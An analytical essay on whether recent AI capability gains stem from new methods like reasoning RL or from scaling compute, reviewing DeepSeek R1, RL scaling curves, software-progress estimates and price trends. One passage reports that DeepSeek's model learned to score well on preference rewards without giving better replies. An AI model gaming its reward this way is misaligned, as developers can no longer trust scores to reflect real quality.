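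R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, imitation training on a wider mix of tasks, and a final stage of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. These additions raised the AIME score by only two points, to 79.8%, so checkable rewards had already produced nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. The additions had a much larger effect on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of which replies users would prefer, where the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

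The same paper describes weaknesses in the method. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of the final stage, because with more training the model found ways to score well without giving better replies. For the same reason, it avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning. It also did little RL on software engineering tasks because their tests take a long time to run, and R1 was not much better at these tasks than DeepSeek-V3.

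### Estimating the gain

OpenAI published less about o1, but its *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that performance rose steadily with more RL and more time spent thinking. Two charts plot AIME accuracy against the logarithm of RL compute and of test-time compute, with no numbers on the compute axes. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord works out that each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% with more test-time compute, and from about 33% to about 66% with more RL.

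The charts show that both kinds of compute help, but not how large an improvement the invention of reasoning training was. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated this in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model's score. They divided this by the compute of the model from which the reasoning model was probably built to get the compute efficiency gain.

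On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 at its high setting showed a roughly ninefold gain over GPT-4o. Two mathematics benchmarks and several other pairs of models gave gains between 1 and 100, with 10 as the central estimate. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. A tenfold gain on these benchmarks with such a small increase in training compute is the clearest support so far for claim (2), that recent gains owe more to methods than to compute.

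The estimate is rough, partly because outsiders have to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. The Claude comparison, for example, assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The estimated gain may also be too small, because OpenAI's later ordinary models had better methods as well as more compute. The fitted curve therefore attributes too much of their improvement to compute and underestimates how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1.

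A larger problem is that reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which allowed Ho and Berg to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

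It is unclear whether to attribute the second half of the gain to the method or to compute, because longer answers require more computation, but a model without reasoning training can't make good use of them. The same difficulty arose with the transformer, whose value depends on the compute used with it. At ordinary answer lengths, the new training alone produced a gain of about three, which is still large for so little extra training compute.

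Ho and Berg also suggest that reasoning training was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer on these benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with the far larger gain that Gundlach's team calculated for the transformer, but their figure is based on loss, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on about 90% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI had scored for both, usually by more than five percentage points. They gained almost nothing on a creative-writing test or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers, so an average over them overstates the benefit for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled at around the time reasoning models appeared.

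### Scaling curves for RL

Claim (3), that the new methods are more than another quantity to scale, depends on what happens when developers keep the method and add compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large public test, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia GB200 processors. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 of these and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, every 100 steps. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

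R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the initial rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The team fitted this curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. A larger mixture-of-experts model also stayed on its curve when the team extended training from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

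The curve flattens much faster than the one for pretraining. For the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2. At that value, the model reaches 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Pretraining also has diminishing returns, but each tenfold increase in compute still removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. ScaleRL had a ceiling of 0.61 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so even after unlimited training on the same problems, the model would still fail more than a third of the time.

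The formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training problems, but developers can change both. Khatri and colleagues tested which changes raise the ceiling and which only help the model reach it sooner.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Longer answers, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More questions in each step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
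| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 in a basic recipe |
| Newer formulas for the update (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Higher ceiling in a basic recipe |
| Continuous generation while the model updates (PipelineRL) | Faster progress, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of normalising the advantages | Little difference |

Methods matter in these results, because a developer with a poor recipe would have reached a lower ceiling and might have concluded that RL had stopped working. But when the team removed components from the complete ScaleRL recipe one at a time, the ceiling barely changed and training mainly became less efficient. Other teams had already published all of these components.

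The larger model surpassed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, ranks model size as the most influential of the quantities that the team scaled. With a sound recipe, scaling up model size, answer length and batch size was the most reliable way to raise the performance ceiling. This counts against claim (3), at least for problems with checkable answers.

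The results of RL are still harder to predict than those of pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which the score rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. Both fit the observed runs almost perfectly, because most developers run out of compute long before the curve flattens. Extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. No published RL forecast extrapolates nearly as far as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pretraining loss. Amodei may well be right that scores rise with the logarithm of training time, but that trend could be the middle of an S-shaped curve that later flattens.

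### Ord's comparison

A developer can improve a reasoning model by training it more with reinforcement learning (RL) or by letting it write more when it answers, which uses more test-time compute. According to Ord, the second is far more efficient. The test-time line in OpenAI's charts is about twice as steep as the RL line, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. For example, increasing test-time compute 100-fold improves the model about as much as increasing RL compute 10,000-fold.

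Taken literally, the readings from the o1 charts give a figure nearer 4,000, because a 60-point gain at 33 percentage points per hundredfold increase needs about 3.6 tenfold increases. OpenAI's later chart for o3 supports Ord's rounder number, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. The same pattern appears between models, since o1 matches o3 by using about three times as many tokens, while o3 had about ten times as much RL.

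Ord then draws on earlier estimates suggesting that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step between whole-numbered GPTs, improves performance as much as a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. By his ratio, the same improvement would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

Scaling up RL was worthwhile because it started from almost no compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that RL could barely be scaled further without large increases in total compute, and that most further gains would have to come from longer answers. Longer answers add a recurring cost, because a company pays for training once but for test-time compute every time someone uses the model.

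The argument drew several replies. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the slope comes from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, and from models whose makers had little reason to use RL efficiently. Khatri and colleagues found that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at much smaller scale. Since o3, companies have also spent much of their effort on extending RL to new kinds of work, which a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure.

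In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), a LessWrong discussion of Ord's essay, commenters tried to explain the shallow slope. Ord had pointed out that RL gives a model very little information per unit of compute, because a long attempt may receive only one score. One commenter objected that a constant disadvantage would shift the line without flattening it, so the disadvantage would have to grow during training to change the slope.

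Longer attempts could increase the compute needed for each training step. Ord noted in reply that R1-Zero's attempts lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If compute per step grows in this way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of steps, this halves the slope of accuracy against the logarithm of compute. This offers an explanation for part of the effect and suggests that developers could improve the slope by controlling the length of attempts. The commenter guessed that matching the gain from a given multiple of pretraining compute would require multiplying RL compute by that number raised to the power of 1.5 or 2, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3.

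Another objection in the same discussion is that the two kinds of compute aren't interchangeable, because more thinking helps a given model only up to a point, and RL raises that point. The commenter doubted that Grok 4 before its RL could match the finished model by thinking a hundred times longer. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive and said that most of its benefit comes this way. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether customers will pay for the longer answers. Ord doubted that someone who pays a dollar a day would ever pay a thousand, while the commenter expected people to pay much more for models that can finish much longer tasks.

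As Epoch AI notes, Ryan Greenblatt replies that this cost should be compared with the cost of a person doing the same task. A model that does a week's work will use more tokens than one that answers a question, just as a person would charge more for it. Only a rise in cost relative to human labour would mean that progress depended on spending ever more on test-time compute. The token counts in METR's data don't show such a rise. When models succeeded at tasks near their 50% time horizon, the cost was about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend as horizons lengthened. The 3% figure is less certain than the trend, because models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

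The price of a given ability also falls quickly. In Epoch AI's example, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve around 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting reached the same score with 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that such prices generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, but warns that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in other work.

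Part of that fall comes from turning long answers into training data. A developer can have an expensive model reason at length, keep the attempts that pass a check, and train a cheaper model to reproduce them. DeepSeek did this twice, first training R1 on selected outputs of an earlier version, then using R1's reasoning to train several much smaller models, which outperformed their ordinary versions. The developer pays for the long reasoning once, during training, and the next model can start from answers that took the previous one long reasoning to produce. Where no reliable check exists, the developer can't tell which answers are worth keeping.

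Ord's observation about the early OpenAI models holds up well, and Epoch AI agrees that more thinking is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve. His forecast is weaker because it relied on a slope that better training methods can change, and on the premise that growth in pretraining had stalled, which Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have since contradicted.

### New abilities or existing ones

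RL only strengthens what a model already does at least occasionally. Some researchers therefore suspect that it only draws out abilities acquired in pretraining. If they are right, reasoning training is less of a breakthrough than it looks, and the pretrained model limits what the training can achieve.

The usual test gives each model many attempts at a problem and counts a success if any of them is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

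1 − (1 − p)^k

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that, across several models and benchmarks, RL-trained models beat the original pretrained models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when each had many. For example, a pretrained model with a 2% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 99% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. RL might raise the 2% to 90%, which matters a great deal to a user with one question, but the model could already solve the problem. RL seemed to make the models more reliable while narrowing the range of problems they could solve at all.

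Others replied that the RL had been too short. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to a summary by Khatri and colleagues, the extra training uncovered solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. A model that small has a lot left to learn, so the result may not hold for large ones.

Both sides had worked with models whose pretraining text outsiders could not fully inspect, and DeepSeek's paper shows why this is a problem. The web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, along with much mathematics and code, so the model had seen plenty of worked reasoning before its RL began. DeepSeek describes RL as picking out the best of the solutions that such a model can already produce.

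*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by using artificial reasoning tasks and controlling what each model sees in pretraining. RL produced real gains, measured over 128 attempts, when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice tasks were just beyond what the model could reliably do. On tasks that were already easy, RL mostly sharpened existing skills. It could also carry a skill into a new setting, but only if pretraining had included at least a little material from that setting. These results could explain why the earlier experiments disagreed, since they used different models and tasks of different difficulty. Because the models were small and the tasks artificial, the results don't show which case is more common at the frontier.

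The distinction between teaching a model new abilities and making its existing ones more reliable matters less for long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will complete the task 37% of the time. The model could already do every step before RL, but in practice it could not complete the task even with hundreds of attempts. Epoch AI likewise cites many of METR's tasks as ones that models could not do before RL, however much test-time compute they used.

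So "elicitation" can fairly describe how RL works and still understate how much it achieves. That description implies that RL depends on pretraining, which fits the finding by Khatri and colleagues that a larger model has a higher ceiling. It doesn't support the idea that RL has replaced pretraining as the source of progress.

### RL's share of training compute

RL at first used far less compute than pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining. In FLOP, the share was probably nearer 0.3%. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million attempts, and if these averaged 6,000 tokens, generating and training on them took about 10^22 FLOP, compared with about 3.3 × 10^24 for pretraining. The share is lower in FLOP because a model generates one token at a time, which leaves much of a processor's capacity idle.

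RL's share of training compute then rose quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. At Grok 4's launch in July 2025, xAI showed a chart, without numbers, in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5. This would have raised RL's share further.

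| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | Probably under 20% | Ho and Berg's estimate for early reasoning models |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.75% of GPU-hours; about 0.3% of FLOP | Published figures; calculation from steps and lengths |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 100% | Unlabelled company chart |
| Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not disclosed | None |

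Outsiders can only estimate a range for RL compute in 2026, from somewhat below pretraining compute to well above it. One commenter on *How well does RL scale?* expected RL to end up with perhaps 70% of training compute, even if it remained less efficient than pretraining, arguing that some skills can only be learned through practice and that text will run out first.

Claim (2) was easiest to defend for the first reasoning models, when the training method was new and took very little compute. Later models use the same basic method with far more compute, so a growing part of their improvement comes from scaling.

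## Statistical estimates of software progress from released models

Experiments test one method at a time, mostly on small models, whereas a released model contains every improvement its developer made, including those never described. Several researchers have therefore used training compute, release dates and benchmark scores to estimate a yearly rate of software progress, meaning the gain in compute efficiency from better methods and better data combined.

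For claim (2) to hold, that recent gains owe more to new methods than to more compute, software progress must be faster than the growth of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by international experts, puts that growth at about fivefold a year for the largest models. Epoch AI's 2024 study attributed most of the progress up to 2023 to compute and data. If new methods have since become the larger contributor, either software progress has sped up or compute growth has slowed.

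### Two ways to estimate the rate

One way researchers estimate software progress is to pick a benchmark score and track the least training compute used to reach it. Suppose the first model to score 50 on some test took 10^25 FLOP in January 2023, another reached the same score with 3 × 10^24 in January 2024, and a third did so with 10^24 in January 2025. The compute needed would have fallen tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year. Researchers repeat this for many scores and take the median or average rate.

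Comparing the training compute of released models with the same score requires little theory, but only a few models set a record for lowest compute at each score, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that naively compounding this fivefold gain every month would imply progress of 5^12, or more than 200 million, times a year.

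The other procedure fits a formula that relates capability to compute and date. Ho and colleagues took the capability scores behind the ECI and assumed

capability = k × ln(training compute) + q

Here k sets how much capability extra compute adds, and q (b in the original) is software quality. The paper estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The paper then measured how fast q rose among the best models from any company.

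In a hypothetical year, the best score rises by 0.69 while training compute grows tenfold. With k at 0.168, the average of the three families, the extra compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, of the rise. Software accounts for the other 0.30. Getting that 0.30 from scale alone would have taken e^(0.30/0.168), or 6, times as much compute, so the year's software progress is equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues found the same annual rate in the real data.

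The estimated rate of software progress depends heavily on k. The Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12, for reasons the team could not explain, and with that value the same example yields about 30-fold progress a year. Estimating k from all models together gives 0.22, which lowers the rate to little more than 2-fold a year. That k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, but the family-based values come from only twelve models.

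Both procedures attribute to software any progress that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for inputs. Any error in the compute figures, the scores or the formula therefore affects the estimate of software progress.

### The estimates

Epoch AI's 2024 study fitted a scaling law in which the loss penalties for limited model size and limited training data shrink with each calendar year as well as with scale. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, which is a nearly threefold drop each year. The original confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, but a recalculation with updated data made it much wider.

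Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimated algorithmic progress by comparing models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the same scores. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median estimate of 16 times a year and a weighted average of about 60 times. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, surveyed the field for Epoch AI and gave a personal best guess of 10 times a year, including post-training.

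| Estimate | Procedure | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 (models from 2012–2023) | Fitted formula, pretraining loss | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted formula, k from Llama families | 6× | 1–50× across families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted formula, k from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
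| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× across capability levels |
| Scher, 2025 | Fixed capability | 16× (median) | Personal guess of 20×, with 2–200× (80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted formula | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Anson Ho, February 2026 | Judgement from all of the above | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The central figures fall on both sides of 5. The table's eight estimates are not fully independent, since Ho contributed to six of them and Scher used Epoch AI's compute figures.

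One rough check compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which used about the same training compute and does far better on MMLU. From the difference, Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency improved 2 to 5 times a year. Ho also finds the guess of 10 times a year a little hard to believe. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain that large a gain.

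The rate of efficiency progress is also important outside the dispute over phases. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers. Sources differ by a factor of ten on the rate, and uncertainty about it accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

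### Why they disagree

The newest models are usually also the largest. If every company multiplied its compute by exactly 5 each year, no statistical method could separate the gains due to compute from those due to software. Separating them depends on exceptions, such as small new models or unusually large old ones, and there are few of these. Estimating k from model families was meant to avoid this problem, but it relies on very few models.

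Companies also keep their compute figures secret, and models without a compute figure are left out of the data. In Scher's data, Grok 3 is the first model at its capability level, although OpenAI's o1 reached that level earlier and plausibly with less compute. The compute needed to reach that level therefore starts too high in the data and falls too fast. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average estimate of progress dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, while the median stayed at 16-fold.

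Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote one of the estimates of 3 times a year, makes a more damaging criticism. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that software quality differs between laboratories and affects how much compute and data they choose to use. A company with better algorithms may see no need for an enormous dataset, while a weaker rival uses one to catch up. Large datasets then appear to help very little, and gains from scale are mistaken for progress over time. If the best companies also have the most data, the fitted formula overstates the gains from scale instead.

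The study calculates its rate by dividing the yearly improvement in the data term by the exponent on training tokens. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed put that exponent at about 0.37, but the study's fit gave about 0.04, so its exponential growth rate could be nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce a threefold yearly gain to a factor of 3^(1/9), or about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the study attributes the low exponent to the size of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when better software was paired with more data, and as 93% when it was paired with less. These numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which nobody has measured.

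The estimates also don't fully account for post-training. Those made since the 2024 study include some of the benefits, but lack reliable figures for the compute used in post-training. They also use scores from models that reason at length, so some of the apparent improvement in training comes from using more test-time compute.

Finally, Scher set out to measure how quickly others catch up with an ability that some model already has. Followers know the goal is reachable, and they can distil the leader's model by training on its outputs. Distillation makes it much cheaper to match an existing model, but a developer can't distil from a model that doesn't exist yet. Claim (2) is about progress at the frontier, which a catch-up rate probably overstates, though it is unclear by how much. Ho and colleagues' main estimate excluded models known to be distilled, and including them changed it only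 from a factor of 6 per year to a factor of 5. But companies often don't disclose distillation, and even o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

### Better data or better algorithms

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the remainder comes from data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 Alibaba model whose design and training setup are practically the same as those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2's data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

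Such gains are easy to mistake for the effect of scale. A model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's kind of text would have been much worse than GPT-4, but nobody released one for outsiders to compare. Millidge also points to spending on Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data written or labelled by people. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI companies. Millidge attributes even the success of RL partly to data, because earlier training had made models good enough to succeed at some practice tasks by chance.

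Millidge bases this claim on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such an experiment. From 2019 to 2025, better text improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12, and better model recipes improved it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the two gains is about two-thirds. The write-up describes the gains as mostly independent, but they must overlap, because together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, while independent gains would have multiplied to 44.

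In this experiment, data counted as better partly because it resembled the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, did worse than those trained on the older web text, probably because such documents do little to help with the English multiple-choice questions used as benchmarks. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text along with the good. However, the experiment left out synthetic data and expert-written text, on which companies now spend heavily.

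Millidge's explanation fits the 2025 estimates better than the 2024 study's. The 2024 study measured loss on standard collections of text, which cleverly chosen training data does little to help a model predict. The scale-dependent innovations identified in the ablation experiments better explain that study's results. The 2025 estimates use benchmarks, where targeted data helps a great deal. According to Epoch AI's essay, capabilities had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, which is hard to attribute to a method whose benefit depends on scale.

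The boundary between data and methods is also unclear. Someone has to invent the classifier that selects useful pages and the procedure a model uses to generate synthetic data. If these count as methods, claim (2) is much easier to defend but also weaker, because a large part of the progress then comes from paying experts to write exercises.

### Rates that measure different things

Three widely quoted figures for software progress roughly agree. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that compute requirements halve every 8 months, Amodei's guess of 4 times a year implies halving every 6 months, and the 3 times a year that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Progress* implies about 7.5. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sorts improvements into five kinds and argues that the figures agree by accident, because they describe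 different things.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Optimizers, mixture-of-experts designs | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and its correct settings |
| Longer inputs | Attention designs that need less memory | Very important, but hard to quantify |
| Fitting the program to the hardware | Faster attention code, less precise arithmetic | Large at first, with a ceiling |
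| Data | Expert-written text, synthetic data, distillation | Important, with no overall figure |
| Changes that Byrnes doesn't treat as efficiency | Human feedback, RL for reasoning, images, tools | Important, but on no common scale |

Byrnes attributes most of Epoch AI's figure to scale dependence, as in the ablation results. Amodei's figure puzzled Byrnes more, because a 4-fold gain every year for seven years would multiply to about 16,000-fold. Byrnes suggests that the figure involves double counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their capacity, then buys more and drops to 40% because they are harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get utilization back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold gain from better software, although an outsider would see only more chips working as well as before. Anyone who multiplies the company's software gain by its growth in chips counts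 the same improvement twice.

This is speculation about what Amodei meant, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. The 16,000 figure is also unfair, because Amodei gave 4 times as the rate in 2025 and said it had probably risen. Byrnes replies that even a generous reading implies at least 3,000.

As a check, Byrnes suggests one plausible split of the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the hardware and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose these factors to show that the account is possible, and other splits would also give 600.

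The classification is useful, but its last row complicates claim (2) by leaving reasoning training out of the efficiency estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly tenfold gain for early reasoning models shows that reasoning training can be included.

### Falling prices

The Price of Progress, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, estimates how quickly the cost of using models fell. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Earlier work based on token prices had found declines by a factor of up to 1,000 a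 year.

Some of that fall comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked only at models with downloadable weights. Any hosting company can sell these models, so their price should stay close to cost. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, the remaining fall was about 3 times a year. For software engineering, the team had only 21 prices, and the uncertainty range included no progress.

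Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the remaining threefold fall. For example, a company might always sell a 50-billion-parameter model, distilling a new version each year from its current best model. Each version would cost the same to run but score higher, so the price of any given score would fall. If the best model improved only because the company bought more chips, this fall would be due to larger training runs, even though it would look like the result of better algorithms.

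Distillation can keep lowering prices after its invention, because a model of fixed size can keep improving as long as its teacher does. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest science scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 among the weakest. This fits the distillation account because abilities near the frontier have only just become available to copy. However, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts designs might also explain the faster fall, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

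So a falling price is poor evidence for claim (2), even if software accounts for the entire decline. Despite lower prices, the total cost of running these benchmarks on the best models stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and write more before they answer.

### Did the rate rise after 2023?

The intervals on these estimates are too wide to show whether software progress has sped up, and the true rate could have doubled or halved undetected. The study that ends in 2023 gives a factor of 3 a year, and later ones give up to 20 or even 60. But the higher figures come from benchmarks instead of loss and include some post-training, and Scher's measure catching up. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker still found a factor of 3 a year in 2025, and Ho and colleagues found roughly the same when they estimated k from all models.

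A fairer test compares periods within one study. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell in ten overlapping bands of capability. Since models reach higher bands later, an acceleration should appear as faster falls in the higher bands. The compute needed fell by factors of 5 and 3 a year in the two lowest bands, between 10 and 400 in the middle ones, and only 2 in the two highest. They also measured how much capability rose each year at a fixed amount of compute. It rose by 1.2 units a year at the two largest budgets, which only recent models have used, compared with a median of about 0.4. But each of those two results is based on only three models, and the rise was even larger at the smallest budget, at 1.6 units. Neither test shows a clear acceleration, and both have too little data to provide strong evidence.

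In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used far more models, though only ones with public weights. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. They then checked whether models from the following months exceeded this boundary. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, the boundary barely moved on four of six benchmarks, which covered knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, but it kept rising on hard mathematics problems.

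Most of these comparisons span only about three months. At 3 times a year, three months of software progress is equivalent to 1.3 times the compute, a shift that could easily go unnoticed. Still, the difference between mathematics and the other subjects suggests that any acceleration was concentrated where a computer can check the answers, which is also where reasoning training works best. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary on a knowledge benchmark but far below it in mathematics, so post-training had much more to add in mathematics.

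So none of the estimates establishes that the yearly rate rose after 2023. Ho thinks it may have, but doesn't know what the rate was before post-training became important. The tenfold gain from early reasoning models is better evidence, because it comes from comparing similar models with and without the new training. But that gain came from a single advance, and the yearly rate would stay higher only if advances of that size kept coming.

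Even if the estimates show no rise, they can be compared with the growth of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, software accounts for about 41% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale at Scher's old assumption of threefold a year, and 59% at Ho's tenfold. Claim (2) could be true or false within that range if it covers all software progress. The version about methods alone is harder to support. If data supplies two-thirds of the software gain, as in the small pretraining experiment, total software progress would have to exceed 100-fold a year before methods contributed more than compute. That experiment had no post-training, so the required rate may be lower in practice.

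Claim (2) is strongest for 2025 because GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 and very likely used less training compute. Its advantage must therefore have come from software, including data, and from longer answers. At OpenAI, at least, more training compute did not drive that year's progress. The largest training runs grew again in 2026, and none of these estimates includes the resulting models.

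## Tests for a change of pace in capability measures

If language models entered a new phase, the best capability scores may have started to rise faster or more slowly around that time. Researchers can look for this change directly in the scores, without the compute figures that companies keep secret and that estimates of software progress depend on.

### The break in 2024

Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The first date makes it harder to credit reasoning models for the faster ECI growth, because OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September 2024.

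Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is a more careful test. It uses four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

The study takes the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and an upward bend means growth became faster than exponential.

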